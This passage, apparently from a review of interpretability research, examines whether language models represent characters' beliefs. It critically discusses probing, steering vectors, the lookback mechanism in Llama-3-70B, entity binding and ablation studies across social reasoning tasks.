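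The probes for the character's belief became less accurate after small changes to the prompt, such as adding ten random tokens before the statement, adding a second statement from another story, or specifying that the statement was about the end of the story. The last of these should have made the task clearer. The accuracy of probes for the facts barely fell. Stating the character's initial belief helped, but a probe may then pick up the belief from the text without any inference from what the character saw. If a state represented Noor's belief for general use, ten irrelevant tokens should not disrupt it. However, the belief may still be represented in a slightly different direction, which a probe would miss.

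Bortoletto and colleagues also checked whether the probes were accurate only because they were flexible. A residual stream contains thousands of numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost anything. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, and probes that used far fewer numbers kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The representations do seem structured, but the shuffling test doesn't rule out spurious correlations. Shuffling also breaks the labels' connection to phrases such as "does not see", so probes that relied on those phrases would fail the test as well.

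### A stronger way to steer

Bortoletto and colleagues' steering method needs no probes. For each training story, they ran the model on the story with the right answer and again with the wrong one, and took the average difference in activations:

v = average of [a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer)].

They computed v for each layer from belief questions only and added a multiple of v while the model processed an answer. The effects were much larger than in the earlier study.

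| Model and question | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat, belief | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% |
| Llama 2 13B chat, action | 78% → 80% | 51% → 71% | 38% → 54% |
| Llama 2 13B chat, backward | 72% → 97% | 48% → 94% | 31% → 87% |
| Llama 2 70B, belief | 90% → 99% | 87% → 97% | 78% → 95% |
| Llama 2 70B, action | 93% → 94% | 52% → 80% | 48% → 73% |
| Llama 2 70B, backward | 73% → 94% | 53% → 92% | 32% → 83% |

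Scores rose on both true and false beliefs, so a preference for one kind of answer can't explain the improvement. The vector can't contain the answers either, because it is the same for every story. The models must have been picking up the information they needed from each story but not using it until the vector was added. This is further evidence of latent competence, this time without a reminder in the prompt.

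It is less clear what the vector represents. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that it isolates taking another agent's perspective. But it is the difference between right and wrong answers, so it may push the model towards whatever answer best fits the text. The vector also improved scores on stories where the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte. They report this as a sign that steering does no harm, but a general push towards answers that fit the story would also raise these scores. Ordinary comprehension questions that don't involve mental states would be a better test.

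The pattern of transfer is another reason for caution. The vector helped more with backward questions than with action questions, although backward questions are supposed to be the hardest. Answers to backward questions, unlike those to action questions, have the same form as answers to the belief questions the vector came from ("Noor believes the pitcher contains..."). The steered models also scored 92% and 94% on false-belief backward questions, far above people's 72%, which may reflect a better fit to BigToM's template more than better mindreading.

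Bortoletto and colleagues tried Zhu and colleagues' method on the same models and got modest gains at best. The method raised the 70-billion-parameter model's false-belief score on action questions from 52% to 55%. The directions that worked well in Mistral may be less important in other models, or the method may be bad at finding the important ones.

Tests on newer models have mostly used one kind of material each. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) computed similar vectors for Gemma-3-4B, but used BigToM's belief questions both to build and to test them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, generated 1,296 short videos of two figures moving around three rooms, where a closed door blocks the view, and paired each video with a written description. In two models that process both video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, they found many heads from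 the middle layers onwards whose activations separated correct from incorrect beliefs. Steering the best heads improved the models' answers.

So the method works outside written stories. But the probes learned to distinguish cases where the viewpoint and conclusion were both correct from cases where either was wrong, which is a looser target than what a character believes. Li and colleagues also repeated the probing on MMToM-QA, an existing set of videos and texts. They found informative heads there too, but to show that one direction works for both datasets, they would have to train on one and test on the other, as Zhu and colleagues did with ToMi.

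### What steering adds to a probe

If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its answers, and pushing them in a random direction doesn't, then the first direction can affect the computation, which a probe alone can't show. The model may still not use that direction when its activations aren't altered.

One problem is that steering vectors can be much larger than a model's natural changes in activation, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports for simple word tasks. In a Llama model, only the intended vector had a large effect. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors chosen for comparison had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random vector had an effect of 0.18. Outperforming a random direction is therefore weak evidence that a steering effect is specific to the intended direction. Zhu and colleagues'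 test of the "true for the character" direction is a more useful comparison, at least for Mistral, because that direction is also meaningful and had no effect.

Another problem is that different states can produce the same change in behaviour. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered OLMo 2 towards the word "thinks", its scores changed in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues' direction can't represent that verb in the statements, because the statements don't contain it. But the direction might still be a general tendency to favour the answer that contradicts the facts, which is how it behaved in DeepSeek.

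Removing a direction from a model's activations is better evidence that the model uses it than adding one, because removal puts nothing new into the activations. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, did this with very simple texts. A typical text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then stops partway through a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual color. They looked for small sets of directions along which copying activations from one text to another would change the model's answer.

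Steele and colleagues found that two sets of directions have different functions. One represents the colour but doesn't distinguish belief from reality. Directions trained to control the colour Anna believes had 87% to 95% of their full effect on the real colour. The other set acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. When they removed the directions that select Anna's belief from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on her belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

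The same study shows how a probe can mislead about where a model uses a distinction. In a 7B Qwen2.5 model, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the sentence about belief from those in the sentence about reality. But the directions that controlled the answer at those words treated belief and reality alike. The model selected between them later, at the question.

Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that a character acquires in different ways. Some texts state the belief, while others leave it to be inferred: Anna painted the cup blue, Ben painted it red, and Carol saw only Anna. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 changed its answer about her belief 99% of the time. In the models without instruction training, directions found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred beliefs, and vice versa, with at least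 74% of their full effect. This is close to what theory-theory requires, which is a single state that different causes can produce. It is also a more demanding test of transfer than changing the question, although the texts follow a few fixed patterns and, as the researchers note, include no questions about what anyone will do.

It isn't clear that the state has much to do with minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared texts about beliefs with texts about a painting of a cup, a film, the past and how things might have been. In three models with about three billion weights each, directions trained on one of these contexts also controlled the others, including belief. A model that uses the same directions for Anna's belief about a cup and for a picture of the cup has a way of keeping several versions of the world separate. The general-tracking account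 predicts this sharing. A theory of mind could be built on the same directions, but it would also need principles that apply to Anna and not to the picture, such as that she will act on the colour she believes the cup to be.

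## How Llama-3-70B keeps track of who believes what

Probing and steering can show that a model has information about a character's belief, but they reveal little about how the model works out that belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation from the story to the answer. Most of their experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers and about ten times as many weights as Mistral-7B.

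### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of simple stories, called CausalToM, so that they could change one detail without affecting the rest. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes is in one of the containers. Some versions also state who can see whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his.

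The prompt also includes the rules that characters form beliefs only by doing something themselves or observing it, and that the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. So if the story doesn't say who can see whom, the answer about Bob and the bottle is "beer" and the answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown".

Llama-3-70B answered correctly 95.2% of the time on stories without statements about who can see whom, and 92.3% of the time on stories with them. An earlier preprint by Prakash and colleagues reported 95.7% and 99%. Many smaller models did badly, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 34.9% and 8.5%. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, enough for more than two billion combinations, so Llama-3-70B can't have memorised the answers one by one.

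However, no character in CausalToM has a false belief. Bob is right about his own bottle, and he either knows what is in Carla's cup or has no belief about it. The stories therefore test whether a model can tell knowledge from ignorance, which children can do before they understand false beliefs.

### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues call the algorithm they found a lookback. It uses two copies of one tag. One copy, the address, is stored with a piece of information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, arrives with the question. The model retrieves the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a numbered ticket.

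Attention heads do the matching. A head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, at the current token, and another list called a key, k, at each earlier token s. The attention it pays to token s is proportional to

exp(q · kₛ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. The product q · kₛ is large when the pointer in the query matches the address in the key, so the head brings back information mainly from the matching token.

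In the restaurant story, the tags record the order in which the characters, containers and drinks are mentioned. Bob is character 1, the bottle is container 1 and the beer is drink 1. Carla is character 2, the cup is container 2 and the coffee is drink 2. The tags would be the same if the story were about other people and other drinks.

At the word "coffee", the model stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to the coffee's own tag, "drink 2". When it reaches a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. These match the copies stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves "drink 2". It then uses that tag as a pointer back to the same word and retrieves "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues call the first retrieval the binding lookback and the second the answer lookback.

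| Layers | Place in the text | Information found there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | The tag for each |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | The tags for Carla, the cup and the coffee |
| 34–52 | The colon at the end of the prompt | The tag "drink 2" |
| After 56 | The same colon | The word "coffee" |

The model processes the story before it reaches the question, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing labelled information is more useful than preparing for every question that might follow.

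### A swap that turns coffee into beer

The best evidence for the tags comes from copying activations from one story into another. In the original story, Bob fills his bottle with beer, Carla then fills her cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes is in the cup. The other story asks the same question, but the drinks are different and Carla goes first, filling her cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the final colon of the tea story into the same position in the original, one layer at a time.

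The algorithm predicts a different answer depending on what the copied activations contain.

| Information in the copied activations | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet about which drink to report | Coffee |
| The tag "drink 1", which belongs to the tea in the other story | Beer |
| The word "tea" | Tea |

The model consistently answered "beer" when the activations came from layers 34 to 52, and it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories when they came from after layer 56. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions and doesn't appear in the tea story, so the copied activations must have directed the model to whichever drink came first.

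In another test, the researchers swapped the tags at "Bob" and "Carla", and those at "bottle" and "cup". The pointer and the address are both copies of these tags, so both should change and still match, and the algorithm predicts that the answer will remain "coffee". But if the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes, and the answer should become "beer". When they swapped the tags at layers 20 to 34, the model switched to "beer" if they held the activations at the drinks fixed, and mostly didn't if they let those change too. These two results would be hard to explain without something like a pointer and an address.

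Prakash and colleagues repeated these experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which also did well on the stories, and found the same algorithm. The Qwen model still used it when the stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks.

### From seeing to believing

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the right answer about Carla and the bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. At the sentence about who can see whom, the model forms a tag for the relation between the two characters. One copy of the tag stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model brings information about Bob into its answer about Carla.

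To test this, they ran the model on a story in which one character can't observe the other, and copied in activations from its run on a story in which she can. The table shows where this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they replaced activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Only the sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| Only the question and what follows it | After 31 |
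| Both places | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two replacements work only when made together. We should expect this if the model is matching a pointer with an address at that stage, because changing only one would leave them mismatched.

The content of the payload, the information the model retrieves, is less certain. When Prakash and colleagues stopped the sentence about who can see whom from drawing on earlier sentences, the swap worked less well. They suggest that the payload is Bob's tag, which the model can then use to find his drink, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters. If Carla can see Bob in such a story, she knows everything that happened, so the payload could mean "Carla knows about Bob's bottle", "Carla knows everything" or merely "do not answer 'unknown'".

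A story in which Carla sees Bob but not a third colleague would distinguish between these possibilities. However, Prakash and colleagues tested three models on stories with three characters, and none could answer reliably when the stories included who can see whom, although all three succeeded without that information. The extra relations make the task harder for anyone, but a model with a general principle that seeing leads to believing should be able to apply it to three people. The failures suggest that the models may have learned something narrower.

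The prompt also states the principle that characters form beliefs by observing actions, so a model may be following an instruction, as it would follow the rules of an unfamiliar game. Steele and colleagues provide better evidence that models can apply the principle without being told it. Their texts about Carol and the two painters don't state it, yet changing which painter Carol saw nearly always changed a model's answer about what she believed.

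They also gave GPT-4o-mini texts that stated someone's belief about an object's colour and then described the object being repainted. If the person saw the repainting, the model gave the new colour as her belief 91% of the time. If she didn't see it, the model kept the old colour 84% of the time. When the text repeated the original belief after the repainting, the model always gave the original colour. The model treated seeing the change as a reason to revise a belief, which is closer to folk psychology than anything in CausalToM. Steele and colleagues attribute the model's inferences from what someone saw to a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe, but they established the effect by changing the text and haven't located the circuit.

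### Noor's milk and a thrilling plot

Prakash and colleagues also looked for the algorithm in BigToM, where characters can have false beliefs. They used a version of the story about Noor the barista in which the right answer is "almond milk", the second milk mentioned. They copied in activations from an unrelated story in which the right answer is "thrilling plot", the first option mentioned. The model answered "oat milk", the first milk in Noor's story, when the activations came from layers 33 to 51, and "thrilling plot" when they came from after layer 59.

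Impressively, a tag from a story about a plot could select a kind of milk. The layers also roughly matched those in CausalToM, and similar swaps suggested a lookback for whether the character noticed the change. But BigToM always describes the original situation before the change, so the right answer is the possibility mentioned first when the character has a false belief and the one mentioned second when she has a true belief. A model could choose the tag "first" whenever it reads that a character does not see something, without working out what she believes.

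Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on BigToM's less regular stories. The tags also occupied quite different parts of the activations in the two sets of stories. The model seems to have used the same method in both, but perhaps not the same internal states. Because the Evans–Davies account requires a common state, it makes the results look more like two narrow models that work alike. Mistral's results were more favourable to a common state, since steering along a direction from BigToM slightly improved its answers about the Maxi-like stories in ToMi.

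### Boxes, tastes and pictures

Language models also use much of this algorithm to process texts that have nothing to do with minds. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that models link things to their attributes by giving both the same internal tag. Later work has mostly tested models on passages that describe which objects are in which boxes.

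*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". To handle objects being put into a box, models used steps similar to a lookback. Probes at the last word could tell whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained to place each object in its box, whichever box the question was about, were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the information they need only once the question is clear, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes.

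Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how Gemma 2 9B tracks the contents of two boxes after a swap. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone swaps their contents. They found that when asked about Box R, the model looks up what was originally in Box S, rather than rewriting its record of both boxes. 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. They note that the mechanism resembles a lookback, including in having a group of heads that select the address.

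Order of mention is only one way to find the right item. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They copied in activations from a second prompt, which asked about Ann and had a list where she came second and loved pie. If the model relied on position, it should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it relied on Ann's name, it should answer "ale", and if it had a direct pointer to the answer, it should answer "pie".

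All three methods influenced the answers in the nine models tested. When the lists had 20 groups of three linked items, position had the most influence at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour, and the other two methods mattered more. The order tags that Prakash and colleagues found are therefore probably only part of what models use in longer stories.

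These lists also show that a model can correctly report a mental state, such as Ann's love of pie, by linking "Ann" to "pie" in the same way that it links a box to a sock. It doesn't need to connect loving pie with ordering it.

Pictures are a closer comparison with belief, because a picture can also be wrong about the world. The directions that select what Anna believes about a cup also work for what a painting shows. Steele and colleagues report that belief was not especially separate from the other contexts they tested. If anything, paintings were, since directions trained on them carried over less well. For both a painting of a photograph and a photograph of a painting, the models used the same store for the colour and a new set of directions to select the nested picture, as they did for what someone used to believe.

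So models use at least some of the same mechanisms for photographs and beliefs. But these directions may not be the tags in a lookback. Steele and colleagues think the directions may be close to the pointer, and say that testing this would require intervening on how the attention heads match pointers with addresses.

If belief tracking depends on a general ability to track people and things, weaknesses in that ability should also cause mistakes about beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found a possible example in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They reused the stories in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge, but asked about Marta, who always knows where it is. The answers about Marta from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still depended on whether David had seen the move. The model had apparently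 not fully separated what Marta knew from what David knew. The researchers also found that models were generally better at reporting plain facts about these scenes than at answering false-belief questions.

### A record of events or a theory of belief

The lookback has some of the features that theory-theorists look for. The visibility step changes what the model attributes to Carla without changing what the bottle contains, and it doesn't depend on particular names or drinks. The same few tags help produce answers for an enormous number of stories, roughly as the Evans–Davies account of tacit knowledge requires. The results also count against the simplest word-association account, on which "Carla" and "cup" just make "coffee" more likely, because the activations that changed "coffee" to "beer" came from a story that contained neither word.

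But a tacit theory of minds also needs states that are about mental states, and it isn't clear that these are. The tags stored at "beer" might represent that Bob believes the bottle contains beer, or only that Bob filled the bottle with beer. In CausalToM, both are always true together. Only the second would be true if Bob filled the bottle with beer from a jug labelled "cider". A record of who did what would still lead to "beer", whereas a representation of Bob's belief should lead to "cider".

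The visibility step is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a security camera replaced Carla and the story said whether the camera could film Bob. A model might use the same lookback to work out what the footage shows, which would suggest that the step tracks where information goes, whether into a mind or a recording. A theory of mind could use such a step, but it would also have to connect Carla's information with what she does. CausalToM doesn't test that connection, because its characters don't want anything and its questions are never about what anyone will do next.

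A mechanism for reporting beliefs may not also produce predictions. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule for deciding which of two people should receive it. Changing one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. Changing another set always changed the person but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a Falcon3 model, where changing the directions for the reported colour also changed the chosen person 49% of the time. The texts weren't about beliefs, but the results show that a model can use partly separate mechanisms to report a fact and to reason from it.

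The lookback gives some support to the idea that models work out what Mary knows about her mouldy crisps only when asked about it. In CausalToM, the model combines the information about what Carla knows only when it processes a question about her belief, and a question about what she will do might not trigger the same retrieval. Prakash and colleagues didn't test questions about actions, so this is only a conjecture. It could be checked by telling Llama-3-70B that Carla wants beer, asking which container she will reach for, and repeating the swaps.

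## Shared components across different social tasks

Social reasoning includes working out where Maxi will look for his chocolate, what an ironic remark means, why someone turned down an offer of money and whether a harmful act was deliberate. If one theory of minds underlies a language model's answers, the same internal components should help with all of these tasks. The work on belief directions and lookbacks can't show this, because it deals almost entirely with stories about what someone believes.

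In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same components for mindreading and for pragmatics (understanding what speakers mean beyond their words). In one of their stories, Luca is stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding and says, "Great, we'll be early." To understand him, Giulia has to realise that he doesn't believe this and doesn't expect her to believe it either. Brain imaging suggests that people use some of the same regions for mindreading and for understanding remarks like this.

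### Scores on 38 datasets

The researchers tested 48 open models on 22 mindreading datasets, including parts of BigToM and SimpleToM, and 16 pragmatics datasets, which covered topics such as irony, metaphor, deceit and indirect answers. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of .68.

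Strong models beat weak ones at most tasks, so the near-perfect correlation between Kosinski's two kinds of false-belief task was little evidence of a single ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore compared two ways of predicting a model's pragmatics scores. Both used the model's rough size and whether it had been trained further after learning to predict text. One also used its mindreading scores, and the other used its general language ability, measured mainly by whether it could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Mindreading scores gave clearly better predictions.

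This rules out general language ability as the whole explanation only in the narrow sense of recognizing grammatical sentences. A model can do that without following a story, but most of the mindreading and pragmatics tasks require it to understand a short text and choose between several answers about it. Scores on stories about physical events would have been a tougher comparison.

The researchers also found no reliable difference in accuracy between mindreading and pragmatics tasks after accounting for differences between models. They had predicted this from the hypothesis that the two share mechanisms, but the result only weakly supports it. A spelling test and a geography test can be equally hard without drawing on the same knowledge, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large difference in either direction.

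### From brain scans to language models

Neuroscientists look for the brain regions involved in mindreading by comparing brain responses to two sets of stories, one about false beliefs and the other about photographs or signs that have gone out of date. Both sets involve something that misrepresents the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind, so regions that respond more strongly to them are good candidates for a mindreading network.

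Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same method on 20 of their models. They recorded every unit (one number in the output of one of the model's layers) just before the model had to answer, and used a statistical test to find the units that differed most between stories that require mindreading and stories that don't. They set these units, at most 1% of the model's total, to zero and gave the model the mindreading and pragmatics tasks again. For comparison, they also disabled an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two sets of stories.

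They adapted four sets of stories from earlier brain studies and had GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones in the same style.

| Story set | Needs mindreading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Tom's keys move while he is out; where will he look first? (Other stories ask what someone wants.) | A printed bus schedule is out of date; what time does it give? (Others describe people, objects or mechanical causes.) |
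| Communication | A remark is ironic or deceitful | A remark is literal or makes no sense in context |
| Economic games | Ben rejects Nora's offer of 1 euro; what does he believe about her? | The same story; how much money will Ben have? |
| Moral intent | Anna knows a rock ledge is unsafe and urges her friend onto it; was that permissible? | Anna steps onto the ledge herself and falls; was that a good idea? |

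In one story, Nora and Ben play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Nora meant to offer half, but a computer glitch changed her offer to 1 euro, so Ben wrongly believes she is trying to cheat him. Other stories in this set involve the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back.

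### Which tasks suffered

Tsvilodub and colleagues report the damage as a fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A fall of 0.25 would take a model from 70% correct to about 64.5%. In the table, "extra" is how much more damage the selected units caused than the comparison units. The last row averages over eight ways of selecting units, three of which used stricter statistical criteria.

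| Stories used to select units | Mindreading: fall | Extra | Pragmatics: fall | Extra | General language: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Communication | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| All four sets together | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
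| Average of all eight | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On average, disabling the selected units lowered performance on both mindreading and pragmatics, and did so reliably more than disabling the comparison units. The extra drop was small, however. A model that starts at 70% on mindreading would fall to about 64.5% without the selected units and about 66% without the comparison units. Despite this average difference, only units selected with the false-belief and game stories did clearly more harm than the comparison units.

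The false-belief stories provide the best evidence for shared parts. Units that the researchers selected without using any ironic remarks or metaphors mattered about as much for pragmatics as for mindreading. Units selected with the game stories had larger effects, but disabling them also reliably harmed general language ability. This may be because the game questions have different kinds of answer options. The options for what Ben believes are sentences about Nora and a glitch, while the options for what he will have are sums of money. The options are already in the model's input when the researchers record its units, so some of the selected units may distinguish sentences from numbers.

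The researchers find it puzzling that the communication stories didn't work, since these are the closest to pragmatics. A similar explanation is possible, because the right answer to every mindreading story in this set is "ironic" or "deceitful", while for every comparison story it is "literal" or "meaningless". The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, where a model's next word is determined, so many of them may have helped produce the answer rather than interpret the remark.

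### Control tasks

Units for understanding minds should matter less for tasks that don't involve minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable fall in general language ability, which they measured with the grammar test and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But with only two such tests, the estimate is very uncertain, and its range includes a fall as large as the one in mindreading. The difference between the damage to pragmatics and to general language (0.17) wasn't reliable either.

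Thirteen of the models were also tested on analogies and on entity tracking, which required identifying what was in one of several boxes after reading a description of their contents. Disabling the selected units usually harmed performance on analogies less than on mindreading and pragmatics, or in a different pattern. But for most ways of selecting units, including those using the false-belief and game stories, entity tracking suffered most. That task involves no people, so the units that best support the case for shared social components seem to matter at least as much for remembering where things are.

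The researchers suggest that mindreading and pragmatics may rely on entity tracking as well as social reasoning, and that this would be true even in a system with a theory of minds. But it is unclear how much of what the tasks share is social, and general entity tracking alone could explain much of the overlap.

They call their evidence "suggestive" partly because it depends on whether the datasets measure what their labels imply. Even people may answer some of these questions with rules of thumb, without thinking about mental causes. Tasks that do require such thought also require general intelligence, and some of the older datasets may have been in the models' training data. Nobody has used brain scans to check whether the new stories engage people's mindreading regions. Disabling units also shows only that a group of units matters, not what any of them does.

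### Ten stories against ten

An earlier study with far fewer stories had mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) mainly looked for units specialised for language, by comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of made-up words. These units were easy to find. Disabling the top 1% made one model continue "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". In all ten models tested, it reduced language performance far more than disabling random units did.

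The mindreading stimuli were only ten false-belief stories and ten stories about outdated photographs or signs. Ten models, none with more than 13 billion weights, were tested on ToMi, the plain, program-generated version of the Maxi task. Disabling the most selective 1% of units hurt performance more than disabling random units in four of the ten models.

Ten stories of each kind is a small sample for finding the units in a language model that prefer belief stories. Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 units of the kind examined, so a 1% selection contains about 1,300. Even if no unit had a real preference for belief stories, about 3,300 would appear to have one at the usual threshold for significance. The selected units could easily be mostly flukes, so the six failures are weak evidence about whether those models have shared parts for mindreading. The four successes are more informative, but they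 come from a single kind of story.

Mindreading units also looked weak in a different kind of model. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units have a spatial layout like that of brain tissue. The network's language units separated sentences from strings of non-words by 1.39 standard deviations, but its mindreading units separated their two sets of stories by only 0.15.

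### Neurons behind nine social tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a better way of choosing what to disable. A unit can respond differently to two stories without affecting the answer to either, so they also estimated how much the answer depends on it. They worked with pairs of almost identical texts that have different right answers, such as one in which Ali sees a candle inside a bakery and one in which Ali sees it outside. The score for each neuron is

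(activation on original − activation on alternative) × slope,

where the slope is how quickly the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron scores highly only if it both registers the difference and influences the answer.

The researchers identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Two social tasks shared roughly 16% of these neurons, while a social task and a task of another kind shared about 6%. As a percentage of all the neurons on either task's list, the overlap was 8.6% and 3.0% respectively.

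This is the clearest sign that some parts serve social tasks in particular, although most of the important neurons still differed from one social task to the next. The effects of disabling them were less clear. When the researchers gave one social task's neurons the values they would have had on the alternative text, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 on non-social tasks. Social reasoning was the only one of the four areas where this difference wasn't statistically significant. The same kind of intervention within formal reasoning lowered accuracy by 32 points.

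The shared neurons may also have little to do with mental states as causes. Only one of the nine social tasks is about beliefs and one about desires, and the desire task asks what Ali wants if Ali goes to the gym every day, which a model could easily answer by word association. Six of the others ask about emotions, whether someone is helping or coercing another person, or whether an act is moral or appropriate. In nearly all of these, one answer is pleasant or good and the other is unpleasant or bad. Neurons that distinguish good from bad could support all six tasks without representing what anybody believes.

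Han and colleagues checked whether shared vocabulary explained their results. Overlap between tasks carried information beyond the similarity of their wording, and GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, didn't separate social from physical and formal reasoning. These checks make it unlikely that the neurons respond only to words about people, but they don't rule out that the neurons distinguish good from bad, which takes more than vocabulary. Including more tasks that combine beliefs with desires, as BigToM's action questions do, would help test this possibility.

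### Altering a tiny share of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for important weights instead of units. They trained no new model. They took stories like Kosinski's and measured how sharply each weight affects the model's error on the final word. Their measure for weight i is roughly

sensitivity = average of (slope of the error with respect to weight i)²,

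where the average is over the stories. They kept the most sensitive weights, removed any that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each of the rest with the average of the other weights in the same part of the network.

Altering about one weight in 100,000 was often enough to lower a model's score substantially. On Kosinski's tasks, Llama 3 8B fell from 61.7% to 49.0% and Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 43.4%, while random changes had no such effect. For each model, the researchers tried a range of proportions and reported the one that lowered its score most, so these figures show the largest drops they found. Even so, the overall score of the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

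The damage extended beyond mindreading. Most of the altered models did worse on the exam questions in MMLU. Wu and colleagues say that subjects related to theory of mind, such as business ethics, suffered most, but the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage of text, which doesn't require understanding other people.

Kosinski's control stories show the same thing. In some of them the label is correct or the object never moves, so the character has no false belief. In Wu and colleagues' results for the 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, scores fell by an average of about nine points on the false-belief stories and about ten on these controls. One model improved from 18.5% to 54.5% on false beliefs about a container's contents, but got much worse when the character had been told the truth.

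Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how models keep track of word order. Attention heads compare lists of numbers, and most of these models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each list by an angle that depends on the word's position. The sensitive weights were concentrated where the model computes these lists. Altering those weights disrupted the position signal and sent attention to the wrong words. Jamba, which doesn't use this encoding, scored slightly higher after the change.

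So the weights matter for theory-of-mind tasks roughly as hearing matters for a child listening to the Maxi story. In a Stevens Institute of Technology news release about the version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking words to form internal "beliefs". The experiments support the more modest claim that models need information about word positions to answer questions about a story.

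### Shared parts and a single theory

On the Evans–Davies account, a single theory requires shared parts. A language model that used entirely separate parts for Tom's keys and Ben's rejected offer would have two narrow models, however well it did on both tasks. But failing to find shared parts is weaker evidence against a single theory than this suggests, because the method may miss them or the network may have backup parts that take over.

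Finding components shared across social tasks doesn't establish that the model uses a single theory, because those components might instead direct attention to the people in a story, keep track of objects, or help the model compare answer options. Disabling any of these would harm many social tasks, even if the model handled each task with its own set of word associations. Disabling components used for general reasoning could have the same effect, which is why tasks without people are important controls.

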